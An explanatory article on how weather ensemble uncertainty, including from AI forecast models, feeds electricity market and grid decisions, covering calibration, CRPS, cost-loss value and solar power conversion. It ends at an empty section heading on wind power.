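# Using Weather Forecast Uncertainty in Energy Decisions: From Ensemble Spread to Solar and Grid Planning

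## What is forecast uncertainty, and who in the energy system uses it?

Forecast uncertainty is the range of weather that could still occur given everything forecasters know about the atmosphere today. It matters for electricity because wind and solar output depends on the weather, while supply has to match demand at every moment. Producers sell their power, and grid operators line up other plants, hours or a day before anyone knows how much sun or wind there will be. Operators have to plan for the net load, which is the electricity demand left after subtracting wind and solar output. Other plants, storage and imports must cover it. An error in the cloud forecast leads to an error in the net load forecast, which costs someone money.

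### Why forecasts are uncertain, and how an ensemble measures it

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and computes each later state from the one before, out to about two weeks. The starting estimate is never exact because stations, balloons and satellites observe only part of the atmosphere. The model is also inexact because it works on a grid of boxes several kilometres wide and can only approximate a cloud smaller than a box. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into different weather within days. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), an announcement from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), most of the information in the starting state is gone after about two weeks. ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation whose global forecasts usually serve as the benchmark.

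Since 1992 ECMWF and the American weather service have dealt with this by running their models many times over. Each run starts from slightly different conditions, or uses slightly different settings for the processes that the model can only approximate, as Kocsis and Baran (2026) describe in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*. The set of runs is an ensemble, and each run is a member. How far the members differ from one another is the spread, usually given as their standard deviation: for $K$ members $f_1, \dots, f_K$ with mean $\bar f$,

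$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k-\bar f)^2}.$$

A hypothetical solar farm can produce up to 100 megawatts (MW). On a settled day under high pressure, all the ensemble members might forecast noon output between 78 and 82 MW. On a day of broken cloud, some members place a gap over the site and others a cloud, so the forecasts might range from 40 to 80 MW. On a thickly overcast day, the members agree again, on a low output, so the spread measures uncertainty about the cloud, not the amount of it. A point forecast, which gives a single value, would be 80 MW for the settled day and 60 MW for the day of broken cloud, with no indication that the second value is much less reliable.

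Hobbs, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *How Can Probabilistic Solar Power Forecasts Be Used to Lower Costs*, plotted two days on the Californian grid and found larger errors in the net load forecast on the cloudier day. At the time, California's grid operator based its safety margin for such errors on the errors of recent weeks, regardless of the weather that morning.

### What makes a forecast distribution good

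People who use an ensemble often read it as quantiles. A quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with a given probability. Output should therefore exceed the 0.9 quantile one time in ten, and fall between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles eight times in ten.

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts and their outcomes, not a single day. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who knows only that the farm exceeds 50 MW at noon on 70% of June days can state 70% every morning that month and be perfectly calibrated, without helping an operator plan for tomorrow. A useful forecast is also sharp, meaning that its distribution is narrow. Kocsis and Baran follow the field's usual rule of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping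 them calibrated.

The opposite fault is underdispersion, which makes a forecast overconfident. The ensemble has too little spread, so outcomes fall outside the forecast range more often than they should. Raw ensembles are often underdispersed, and users correct them statistically before relying on the probabilities.

One score covers both properties. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast distribution $F$ with the outcome $y$:

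$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than $z$, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the value that occurred. Lower is better. For an ensemble of $N$ members $x_1,\dots,x_N$ the integral comes down to simple arithmetic, in a form that Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) give in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*:

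$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}|x_n-y|-\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{n,m}|x_n-x_m|.$$

The first term is the average distance between the ensemble members and the outcome. The second term, half the average distance between members, is subtracted to give credit for spread. A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. The score has the same units as the quantity being forecast.

Suppose that on days of broken cloud the invented farm delivers 40, 60 or 80 MW, each equally often. A calibrated three-member ensemble forecasts 40, 60 and 80 MW. An overconfident ensemble has the same mean but forecasts 58, 60 and 62 MW. If the farm delivers 40 MW, the calibrated members miss by 0, 20 and 40 MW, an average of 20 MW. Subtracting the 8.9 MW credit for spread gives a score of 11.1 MW. The other scores are calculated in the same way.

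| Output that occurs | Calibrated ensemble (40, 60, 80) | Overconfident ensemble (58, 60, 62) | Point forecast (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | 11.1 | 19.1 | 20.0 |
| 60 MW | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 80 MW | 11.1 | 19.1 | 20.0 |
| Average CRPS (MW) | 8.9 | 12.9 | 13.3 |

The overconfident ensemble scores very well on days when output is 60 MW. But over many days it scores hardly better than the point forecast, because the outcome falls outside its range of 58 to 62 MW two times in three.

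Forecasters can check for this fault in several ways. One is to count how often the outcome falls between the lowest and highest members, which for a 50-member ensemble should be 49 times out of 51, or about 96% of the time. Another is to plot a histogram of each outcome's rank among the sorted members. All ranks should be equally common if the ensemble is calibrated, but an underdispersed ensemble produces too many outcomes at the lowest and highest ranks, which makes the histogram U-shaped. A third check divides the spread by the typical error of the ensemble mean. The ratio should be near 1, and a lower value indicates overconfidence.

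For a yes-or-no event, such as output above 50 MW, the standard plot for checking calibration is the reliability diagram. The forecaster groups past forecasts by stated probability (about 10%, 20%, 30% and so on) and calculates how often the event happened in each group. The diagram plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, so the points for a calibrated forecast lie on the diagonal. If events with a stated probability of 90% happened only 75% of the time, that point lies below the diagonal. An overconfident forecast often errs at the low end too, where events with a stated probability of 10% might happen 25% of the time, and its curve is therefore flatter than the diagonal.

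*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) includes such diagrams for 1 mm of rain in six hours. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and Google's previous model were overconfident, while the curve for Google's newest model lay closer to the diagonal and stayed there throughout the 15-day forecast. The forecasts were checked against satellite estimates that were also among the newest model's training data, which may make that model look more reliable than it is.

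### The ensembles of 2026

Until recently, every operational ensemble came from a physics-based model, which solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. AI ensembles now run alongside them. A neural network trained on decades of past weather takes in the latest states of the atmosphere and random noise, predicts the state some hours later, and repeats the step from its own prediction. Each ensemble member receives different noise, and the network is trained so that the resulting differences between members roughly match the real uncertainty.

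| Ensemble | Type | Members | Grid spacing near the surface | Range | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ENS | Physics | 51 | about 9 km | 15 days | Present resolution since June 2023 |
| ECMWF AIFS ENS | AI | 51 | about 31 km | 15 days | July 2025; version 2 in May 2026 |
| GenCast (Google DeepMind) | AI | 50 or more | about 25 km | 15 days | December 2024 |
| FGN, or WeatherNext 2 (Google DeepMind) | AI | 64 | about 25 km | 15 days | June 2025 |
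| WeatherNext 3 (Google) | AI | 64 | about 10 km | 15 days | August 2026 |
| HGEFS (NOAA) | Physics and AI | 62 | about 25 km | 10 days | December 2025 |

ECMWF (2025) began running its AI ensemble operationally alongside its physics-based one on 1 July 2025. Kocsis and Baran report that the AI system produces forecasts ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. It still depends on the physics-based system for the estimate of the atmosphere that its forecasts start from. When ECMWF was about to change the physics-based system in May 2026, the new starting data raised the first AI version's air temperature errors by up to 20% in tests, so ECMWF retrained the AI model to match (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*). ECMWF lists solar radiation at the ground and wind at 100 metres, roughly the height of a turbine, among the second version's outputs.

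Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model, like those used to generate images. It begins each forecast step with noise and refines it over several passes. In *GenCast predicts weather and the risks of extreme conditions*, Price and Willson (2024) report that it was more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable and lead time. Its successor, FGN (functional generative network), needs only one pass per step. Alet and colleagues trained four of these networks separately and drew an equal share of the ensemble members from each, so that the spread also reflects uncertainty about the model itself. FGN's CRPS was on average 6.5% lower than GenCast's.

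The long time steps of GenCast (12 hours) and FGN (six hours) were a drawback for solar power, and FGN forecasts neither solar radiation nor cloud cover. WeatherNext 3 forecasts both in hourly steps. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) names grid operators and renewable developers among the intended users. The model also uses satellite images directly as input and issues a new forecast every hour, although Google limits the runs between the main six-hourly ones to 48 hours ahead.

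In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has combined the two approaches in a hybrid ensemble that pools 31 physics-based members with 31 from an AI model. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) calls it the first of its kind at an operational weather centre, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that it consistently outperforms either half alone. For local detail, NOAA put a newer regional system into service on 3 November 2026. It includes an ensemble on a 3 km grid that covers North America. Many other national centres also run global ensembles, and ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes an archive that collects them from 13 centres.

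### One electricity day

The decisions that use these forecasts come in a fixed order. One such forecast is of the power that the hypothetical solar farm will deliver at noon on a Tuesday with broken cloud.

Around midday on Monday, the farm's owner or a trader acting for the owner decides how much of Tuesday's output to sell in the day-ahead market, and at what price. They need a forecast that extends about 24 hours ahead for the noon hour and further for the evening. If the owner sells 60 MW and the farm delivers more or less than that, the owner faces an imbalance cost, the money a producer pays or forgoes when its output differs from what it sold.

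The next decision is unit commitment, which means choosing which power plants to start and keep running. Large thermal plants need hours to start, so this choice has to be made before Tuesday's weather is known. In much of North America, an independent system operator (ISO), which runs both the grid and its markets, makes the decision within the day-ahead market, normally using a single forecast of net load. In most of Europe, plant owners decide for themselves, based on what they have sold.

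Newer forecasts arrive through Monday night and Tuesday morning. If the members now cluster around 45 MW, a European trader can buy back 15 MW in the intraday market, where producers and suppliers correct their positions until shortly before delivery, and a battery owner can decide to keep the battery charged. North American ISOs instead update the schedule as the hour approaches. Fresh forecasts are most useful at this stage. Rasp and colleagues estimate that issuing a forecast every hour, rather than every six hours as most global models do, gains two to three hours of lead time for rain.

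At noon the farm delivers 40 MW. The owner is 5 MW short of the corrected position and pays for the difference. The system operator is now responsible for balancing the whole grid, and in California its software adjusts the plants every five minutes.

The operator can do this only with plants that are able to respond, so it arranges beforehand for reserve, which is capacity kept ready to cover errors in the net load forecast or the failure of a plant. ISOs buy reserve together with energy in both the day-ahead and real-time markets, while European grid operators mostly hold separate auctions for it. Both decide how much to buy before they know how wrong the forecast will be.

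### Five uses of a probabilistic forecast

Hobbs and colleagues group the ways operators and market participants can use probabilistic forecasts into five activities. The least demanding is operator awareness, which requires no change to the scheduling software. Control room operators know that the single net load forecast may be wrong, and they adjust schedules by hand during the day. A display with forecast ranges and warnings of steep changes in net load helps them anticipate problems. The display is hard to design because a full distribution contains far more information than a median, and operators have little time to search through it.

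Plant owners also use forecast uncertainty to hedge their risks. A solar producer can change how much it sells a day ahead, buy a contract that caps the price of covering a shortfall, or charge an on-site battery. It also benefits from knowing how its output moves with the market, because when one farm is cloudy, all the others may be too, which makes power expensive to buy back.

To decide how much reserve to buy, the operator needs a quantile of the possible errors in its net load forecast. It might buy enough to cover the 97.5th percentile and accept a shortage in the remaining 2.5% of cases. Traditional methods estimate that percentile from past errors. A probabilistic forecast lets the operator estimate it from the weather expected that day, and buy less for a clear afternoon than for one with broken cloud.

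Whichever quantile an operator chooses, reserves bought for a whole region may not reach the place that needs them if power lines are congested. The fourth use, defining contingencies, addresses this by testing the schedule against particular events. Operators have long required that the grid survive the loss of any one large component. They can also require a workable schedule for cases in which net load is well above or below the forecast. These cases can come from scenarios, which are possible paths of weather or net load through all the hours of the planning period. Unlike separate quantiles for each hour, a scenario can show whether a battery that has covered a cloudy afternoon will have any charge left by evening.

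Explicit stochastic optimisation, the most thorough of the five methods, gives every scenario a probability and a cost, then finds the schedule with the lowest average cost, counting the adjustments operators would make as the weather became clear. In theory no other method can do better, and hydropower operators around the world have used it successfully. But when Hobbs and colleagues wrote in 2022, it was the only one of the five that was not part of North American ISOs' scheduling processes. The problem grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities and decision stages, the probabilities of extreme events are hard to estimate, and market participants already complain that they cannot see how the software arrives at its results. Hobbs and colleagues suggest optimising over a few crucial scenarios and keeping ordinary reserves for everything else.

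## How does a probability become a decision, and what is it worth?

When the forecast chance of a shortfall is 40%, an operator still has to decide whether to start the backup plant. The simplest model of that choice, called the cost-loss model, has two actions and two outcomes. Meteorologists have used it since at least the 1920s. It gives the probability at which a user should act, and that threshold can be used to measure how much a forecast saves.

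### The cost-loss rule

A hypothetical electricity supplier buys most of its power from solar farms. Starting a backup plant costs 10,000 dollars for the day, whether or not the supplier needs it. If the plant stays off and the farms deliver too little, the shortfall costs 100,000 dollars. In general, protection costs $C$ and an unprotected event costs $L$.

| | Shortfall | No shortfall |
|---|---|---|
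| Backup plant on | $C$ | $C$ |
| Backup plant off | $L$ | 0 |

Now consider only the days on which the probability of a shortfall is $p$. Running the plant costs $C$ on every one of them. Leaving it off costs $L$ on a fraction $p$ of those days and nothing on the rest, an average of $pL$. Running the plant is therefore cheaper when

$$C < pL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The fraction $C/L$ is the cost-loss ratio. The supplier's ratio is 0.1, so it should start the plant whenever the chance of a shortfall exceeds 10%. Over 100 days with a 15% chance of a shortfall, it will run the plant needlessly about 85 times but spend 1 million dollars to avoid losses of 1.5 million. A user who acts only when the event is more likely than not is using a threshold of 50%, which is right only if protection costs half the loss.

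Protection is often incomplete. If the backup plant leaves a loss $R$ uncovered, the supplier compares $C + pR$ with $pL$, and the threshold rises to $C/(L-R)$. The rule also assumes that the user cares only about average cost. If one bad day could bankrupt a company, it should act at a lower probability. The rule covers only yes-or-no decisions, whereas a producer choosing how much power to sell needs a quantile of the forecast distribution.

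Few people have measured real cost-loss ratios. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson lists some estimates from other fields: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All are low, so these users should often prepare for weather that probably won't happen.

### Relative economic value

To work out what a forecast is worth, one has to know what the user would have done without it. A supplier that knows only the long-run frequency of shortfalls, $o$, has no way to tell one day from another. It can protect every day at a cost of $C$, or never protect and lose $oL$ per day on average, and it will choose the cheaper. With perfect foresight it would pay for protection only on the days that need it:

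$$E_{\text{climate}} = \min(C,\, oL), \qquad E_{\text{perfect}} = oC.$$

Relative economic value is the share of the possible saving that a real forecast achieves:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{climate}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{climate}} - E_{\text{perfect}}},$$

where each $E$ is an average expense. A perfect forecast has a value of 1. A forecast that saves nothing compared with the long-run frequency has a value of 0, and a negative value means that the user would have done better to ignore it.

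Suppose that over 100 days the supplier faces a 40% chance of a shortfall on 10 days and a 2% chance on the other 90. It should expect 4 shortfalls on the risky days and 1.8 on the others, or 5.8 in all. In thousands of dollars, the expected costs are:

| Strategy | Days of backup | Uncovered shortfalls | Total cost | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 5.8 | 580 | 0 |
| Always act | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | −0.80 |
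| Act when the probability exceeds 10% | 10 | 1.8 | 280 | 0.57 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.8 | 0 | 58 | 1 |

Never acting is the cheaper of the two fixed strategies, so its cost of 580 is the baseline. Following the probabilities saves 300 of a possible 522, a ratio of 0.57. Most of the remaining cost comes from the 1.8 shortfalls on days when the risk was only 2%. The supplier is right to accept them, since covering those 90 days would cost 900 to avoid a loss of 180.

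A best-guess forecast has no value here, even though it's correct on about 94 of the 100 days. A shortfall is less likely than not even on the riskiest days, so the best guess is always "no shortfall", and a supplier that follows it never acts.

Wrong probabilities can reduce a forecast's value to zero or make it negative. If the forecaster reports the 40% days as 5%, the supplier never starts the plant and its cost is again 580, so the value is 0. If the forecaster reports the 2% days as 12%, the supplier runs the plant every day and pays 1,000, so the value is about −0.8.

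### Why a yes/no forecast suits few users

Two numbers describe the quality of a yes/no forecast. The hit rate $H$ is the share of events that the forecast predicted. The false alarm rate $F$ is the share of days without the event on which the forecast nevertheless predicted it. A user who acts on every warning pays $C$ for each hit and each false alarm, and $L$ for each miss. Writing $\alpha$ for $C/L$ and dividing by $L$ gives

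$$V = \frac{\min(\alpha, o) - F\alpha(1-o) + Ho(1-\alpha) - o}{\min(\alpha, o) - o\alpha}.$$

This simplifies differently on either side of $\alpha = o$:

$$V = 1 - F - (1-H)\,\frac{o}{1-o}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \quad (\alpha \le o), \qquad V = H - F\,\frac{1-o}{o}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ge o).$$

The left-hand expression rises with $\alpha$ and the right-hand one falls, so the value peaks where they meet, at $\alpha = o$. There both equal $H - F$. A yes/no forecast is therefore worth most to the user whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event. For that user, always acting and never acting cost the same, so knowing the event's long-run frequency doesn't help them choose. A user with very cheap protection does well by protecting every day, and each event that the forecast misses costs more than many needless precautions. When protection is very expensive,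 the cost of false alarms cancels the saving.

Warnings on the supplier's ten risky days would have a hit rate of 4/5.8, or 0.69, and a false alarm rate of 6/94.2, or 0.06. Their value peaks at 0.63 for a user whose backup plant costs 5.8. At a cost of 10, the formula gives 0.57, as in the table.

The forecaster issuing those warnings had to choose one threshold for everyone. Suppose a sharper forecast splits the ten risky days into four with a 70% chance of a shortfall and six with a 20% chance. A second supplier faces the same shortfalls, but its backup plant costs 50, so its cost-loss ratio is 0.5.

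| Forecast issued | Supplier paying 10: cost ($V$) | Supplier paying 50: cost ($V$) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on all ten risky days | 280 (0.57) | 680 (−0.34) |
| Warning on the four riskiest days only | 340 (0.46) | 500 (0.28) |
| Probabilities | 280 (0.57) | 500 (0.28) |

The probabilities are best for both suppliers because each can apply its own threshold, whereas neither set of warnings is best for both. The sharper forecast doesn't change the first supplier's decisions, since 20% and 70% are both above its 10% threshold. The second supplier had no use for the forecast until the 70% days were separated from the rest.

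ECMWF's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* (1998) reports the same effect in real forecasts (EPS stands for ensemble prediction system, the ensemble's name at the time). The event, forecast six days ahead, was a temperature more than 4°C above normal at a height of about 1.5 km over Europe. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 got 40% of the value of a perfect forecast by acting at a probability of 10%, but got no value by waiting until the probability passed 50%.

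### What calibration guarantees, and what it doesn't

Calibrated probabilities can't leave the user worse off on average than the long-run frequency would. To prove it, sort the days by stated probability and look at those with a particular value $p$. Calibration means that the event happens on a fraction $p$ of them, so acting costs $C$ per day and not acting costs $pL$. A user who follows the cost-loss rule takes the cheaper option and pays $\min(C, pL)$. A user who knows only the long-run frequency pays either $C$ or $pL$ on those same days, depending on which fixed strategy they chose, and neither is less than $\min(C, pL)$. This holds for every value of $p$, so it also holds for the average over all days:

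$$E_{\text{forecast}} = \overline{\min(C,\, pL)} \;\le\; \min(C,\, oL) = E_{\text{climate}}.$$

The bar denotes that average. The last step uses the fact that calibrated probabilities average out to $o$.

The two sides are equal whenever every stated probability falls on the same side of $C/L$. Like the unchanging 70% forecast for June, a 5.8% chance stated every morning is calibrated but worth nothing to the supplier, which never acts. The same is true if the calibrated probabilities vary between 3% and 9%. For a user who would otherwise never act, the saving per day is the average of $pL - C$ over all days, with negative values counted as zero. The supplier saves 30 on each of ten days, which accounts for the entire 300.

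The guarantee holds only on average, so following a good forecast can still be expensive in an unlucky season. It also requires the forecast to be calibrated over the days when the user makes decisions. If a forecast is calibrated over the year but overconfident in winter, the guarantee does not apply to a supplier that needs backup only in winter.

Murphy (1977) compared probability forecasts with yes/no forecasts and with the long-run frequency of the event. Calibrated probabilities were more valuable at every cost-loss ratio. When probabilities are miscalibrated, either alternative can be more valuable for some users, but in the real and invented forecasts Murphy examined, moderately unreliable probabilities were still more valuable at most or all ratios.

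Moderate errors in a probability often do little harm, because an error costs the user money only if it moves the probability across their threshold. Reporting 40% as 25% doesn't change the supplier's decision, since both are above its 10% threshold. But thresholds differ, so an error that doesn't affect one user can be expensive for another. If the forecaster reports the 2% days as 8%, a supplier with a ratio of 0.1 makes the same decisions as before. A supplier with a ratio of 0.05 starts running its plant every day, and the value of its forecast drops from 0.57 to 0.

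### The fair rival to an ensemble

Comparing the ensemble with a best guess of "no shortfall" overstates the ensemble's value because it treats the point forecast as a certainty. Anyone with an archive of past forecasts and outcomes can turn the point forecast's past errors into probabilities. An ensemble has to outperform this point forecast with historical errors to show that its spread adds value.

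*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to turn single-valued forecasts into probabilities using only pairs of past forecasts and outcomes. It assumes that high outcomes are more likely when the forecast is higher. To find the chance that a solar farm will deliver less than 35 MW, the method sorts past cases by forecast and marks each with a 1 if output fell below 35 MW and a 0 if not. With forecasts of 20, 30, 40 and 50 MW, the marks might be 1, 0, 1, 0. The chance of low output shouldn't rise as the forecast rises, so the method averages the two middle marks, which break that order, and the probabilities become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Repeating this for every output level gives a full distribution for each forecast.

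The method has no settings to tune, and its distributions have the lowest CRPS on the archive of any consistent with the ordering. Walz and colleagues applied it to ECMWF's single forecast of upper-air temperature over Poland, three days ahead. They trained it on 5,114 past cases and produced calibrated ranges for February 2017 with a tiny fraction of the computing an ensemble needs.

Such a method can't tell apart two days with the same point forecast. Whether that matters to the supplier depends on where its risk comes from. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 MW every day, and the forecast shows a surplus of 5 MW on the ten risky days and 40 MW on the other 90. Historical errors then put the chance of a shortfall at about 40% on the risky days and 2% on the others, and the supplier gets the full value of 0.57 without an ensemble.

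Suppose instead that the forecast surplus is 10 MW on all 100 days, but the standard deviation of the errors is 40 MW on ten days of broken cloud and 5 MW on the other 90, which are settled. The true chances of a shortfall are again about 40% and 2%. The archive mixes the two kinds of day and gives a chance of about 6% every day, so the supplier never acts and the value is 0. An ensemble with a wide spread on the ten cloudy days and a narrow one on the rest would bring the value back to 0.57.

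The shape of the distribution can also help identify riskier days. If most members predict good output but a few predict thick fog, the chance of a severe shortfall is higher than in a symmetrical ensemble with the same mean and standard deviation. An ensemble therefore outperforms a fair benchmark only if its spread or shape identifies the riskier days. Adding members doesn't help if their spread is the same every day.

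Early studies of temperature forecasts found little value in the ensemble spread. *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, a 2003 study of forecasts for a single site, found that past error statistics gave probabilities as good as any method that used the spread. Using the raw spread gave worse forecasts, and at some lead times they were worse than the long-run climate. *Comparing the ensemble mean and the ensemble standard deviation as inputs*, from the same year, found the ensemble mean about four times as useful as the spread at short lead times and 10 to 20 times as useful at medium ones. These results still support running an ensemble, but only because averaging its members makes a better point forecast.

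The evidence from that year is mixed. *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration of Medium Range Ensemble Temperature Forecasts* found that the spread did carry significant information, and could predict day-to-day swings in uncertainty of 20% to 55% of its average level. Swings of that size may be too small to improve a temperature forecast noticeably. They are weak evidence about solar power, where uncertainty can differ far more between a settled day and one with broken cloud.

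Palmer and Richardson (2014) report in *Decisions, decisions…!* that adding past errors to ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast made it more valuable, but that the ensemble was still more valuable in the medium range, from a few days to about two weeks ahead. Correcting the ensemble statistically would increase its advantage.

Researchers now use the same conversion to compare weather models. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) turns the single forecasts of AI and physics-based models into probabilities before scoring them, and *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) does the same for extreme weather. The 2026 paper fits the distributions to the same period it tests them on, so its scores show the best each model could achieve, whereas a supplier can fit them only to past cases.

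### Measured value curves

A value curve plots $V$ against the cost-loss ratio to show which users a forecast can help. The first influential curves came from ECMWF and the American weather service around 2000. In *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, Richardson (2000) found that probabilities from the ensemble were worth more than a single forecast from the same model, and for many users worth more than even a single forecast made closer to the event. Richardson judged the gain comparable to that from many years of work on the model.

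Zhu and colleagues (2002), in *The Economic Value of Ensemble-Based Weather Forecasts*, found that an ensemble was useful to a much wider range of users than a single forecast. Beyond about four days, it was worth more to all of them, even if the single forecast came from a model with a finer grid. They attributed the advantage to the choice of probability threshold for acting and to the ensemble's ability to separate predictable days from unpredictable ones. A single forecast combined with its historical errors can also offer a choice of threshold, but it can't separate the days this way.

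Richardson plotted the curve for five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in winter 2001–02. The single forecast reached a value of about 0.4 for users with a ratio near 0.3. It had no value for ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6, which include all the real-world ratios from raisins to road grit. The ensemble had value well below 0.2 and well above 0.6. Palmer and Richardson found the same pattern for heavier rain in Europe in the summer of 2014, and Richardson, in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, found it for temperatures seven days ahead in the winter of 2021–22.

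Even ensembles have limited value at very low ratios. The AI models in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) had little value for rain or wind speed when the ratio was below 0.01. Ensemble size is one likely reason. Probability is usually estimated as the share of members that forecast the event, so the lowest nonzero probability 50 members can give is 2%. A user with a threshold of 0.5% can't tell whether the true chance is above or below it. In an idealised calculation, Richardson found that ensembles of several hundred members could still bring gains for rare events and users with low ratios, although most other users gained little beyond about 50 members.

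The most detailed recent curves are for an AI ensemble. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) started with Aardvark Weather, a neural network that turns raw observations directly into a single forecast. They added random variation to two of its components and retrained it to produce a 49-member ensemble. They compared the two systems on 337 forecasts from 2018. The events being forecast were values above the local 90th percentile or below the 10th, so each happened about 10% of the time.

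One day ahead, on a global grid, the single forecast had value for cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56. The ensemble's range was 0.01 to 0.89. By day 10 the peak value of the single forecast, averaged over six weather variables, had fallen to 0.07, while the ensemble still reached 0.32. The results at weather stations differed sharply between temperature and wind:

| Event at weather stations | Days ahead | Peak $V$, single forecast | Peak $V$, ensemble |
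|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually warm or cold | 1 | 0.47 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Unusually warm or cold | 10 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Strong wind | 1 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Strong wind | 7 or more | none | none |
| Calm | 1 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Calm | 5 or more | none | none |

Almeida and colleagues scored the single forecast as a plain yes or no, with a probability of either 0 or 1, which makes the comparison with the ensemble unfair. This scoring is common practice, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of rain forecasts up to six hours ahead, uses it too. Some of the ensemble's lead must come simply from letting each user choose a probability threshold, which the single forecast would also allow if its historical errors were used to give it probabilities. Some comes from better accuracy, since the retraining cut the error of the mean forecast by 11% on average on the grid, and by 10% to 17% for wind at the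 stations. The comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the ensemble's spread identifying the riskier days.

The ensemble's advantage for strong wind also doesn't extend to every user. One day ahead, the ensemble had value for ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, and the single forecast had value for ratios from 0.08 to 0.28. A user with a ratio of 0.27 would therefore have benefited only from the single forecast. This may be the exception Murphy described for miscalibrated probabilities, because the station ensemble was slightly underdispersed and Almeida and colleagues applied no statistical correction.

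The wind results are discouraging for energy users. Calm weather leaves wind farms idle, and even one day ahead the ensemble captured only 14% of the saving that a perfect forecast of calm would bring. Across the stations as a whole, users would have done no better with the ensemble than by relying on how often such conditions occur in the long run, from the fifth day on for calm and from the seventh for strong wind. However, these results are for wind at 10 metres, well below the height of a turbine, and the model tested remains considerably less accurate than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

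## How is a weather ensemble turned into calibrated probabilities of solar and wind power?

A weather ensemble forecasts sunlight and wind at points on a grid, but a supplier deciding whether to start its backup plant needs probabilities of power output in megawatts. To produce them, forecasters estimate the sunlight or wind at the site for each ensemble member and convert it to power. They then correct the resulting distribution using past errors, and link the forecasts across sites and hours into scenarios.

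### From sunlight to solar power

Weather models forecast the sunlight reaching a horizontal surface, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Forecasters can calculate the clear-sky irradiance, the amount that would arrive without cloud, far in advance because it depends mostly on the sun's position, with small adjustments for water vapour and dust. Nearly all the uncertainty is therefore in the clear-sky index, which is the forecast sunlight divided by the clear-sky irradiance. The index is about 1 without cloud and much lower under thick cloud.

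Solar panels are tilted, and many turn to follow the sun, so forecasters next calculate how much light hits the panels by splitting it into the direct beam and the diffuse light from the rest of the sky. Jascourt, Doubleday and colleagues (2023), in *Solar Uncertainty Management and Mitigation for Exceptional Reliability in Grid Operations (SUMMER-GO)*, describe how the forecasting company Maxar did this for solar plants in Texas. Its software worked minute by minute and added random fluctuations, because weather models miss the brief shadows of individual clouds. It then estimated power from the plants' past output. Small mistakes in these steps can cause large errors. For some weather models, the software at first treated sunlight at a single instant as an average over the preceding interval, so the calculated direct beam almost vanished in the last few hours of the day, even in sunny weather.

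Two properties of the equipment also matter. Panels lose efficiency as they heat up, typically about 0.4% for every degree above 25°C. Inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid, have a maximum output, and owners often install more panels than the inverters can handle in full sun. For panels rated at $P_{\text{panel}}$ and inverters rated at $P_{\max}$, a simple formula is

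$$P=\min\Big(P_{\max},\; P_{\text{panel}}\cdot\frac{G}{1000}\cdot\big[1-0.004\,(T-25)\big]\Big),$$

where $G$ is the sunlight on the panels in W/m² and $T$ is their temperature in °C. Suppose the hypothetical 100 MW solar farm has 125 MW of panels. On a midsummer day the air is at 25°C, and full sun heats the panels by another 25 degrees.

| Sunlight on the panels (W/m²) | Panel temperature (°C) | Panel output (MW) | Delivered to the grid (MW) |
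|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 35 | 48 | 48 |
| 700 | 42.5 | 81 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 112.5 | 100 |

Forecasters should convert each ensemble member to power before averaging. If half the members have a cloud over the farm (400 W/m²) and half have a gap there (1,000 W/m²), the average output is 74 MW. Converting the average sunlight of 700 W/m² instead gives 81 MW, which is too high, mainly because averaging first hides the sunny peaks that the inverters would cut off.

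### From wind to wind power

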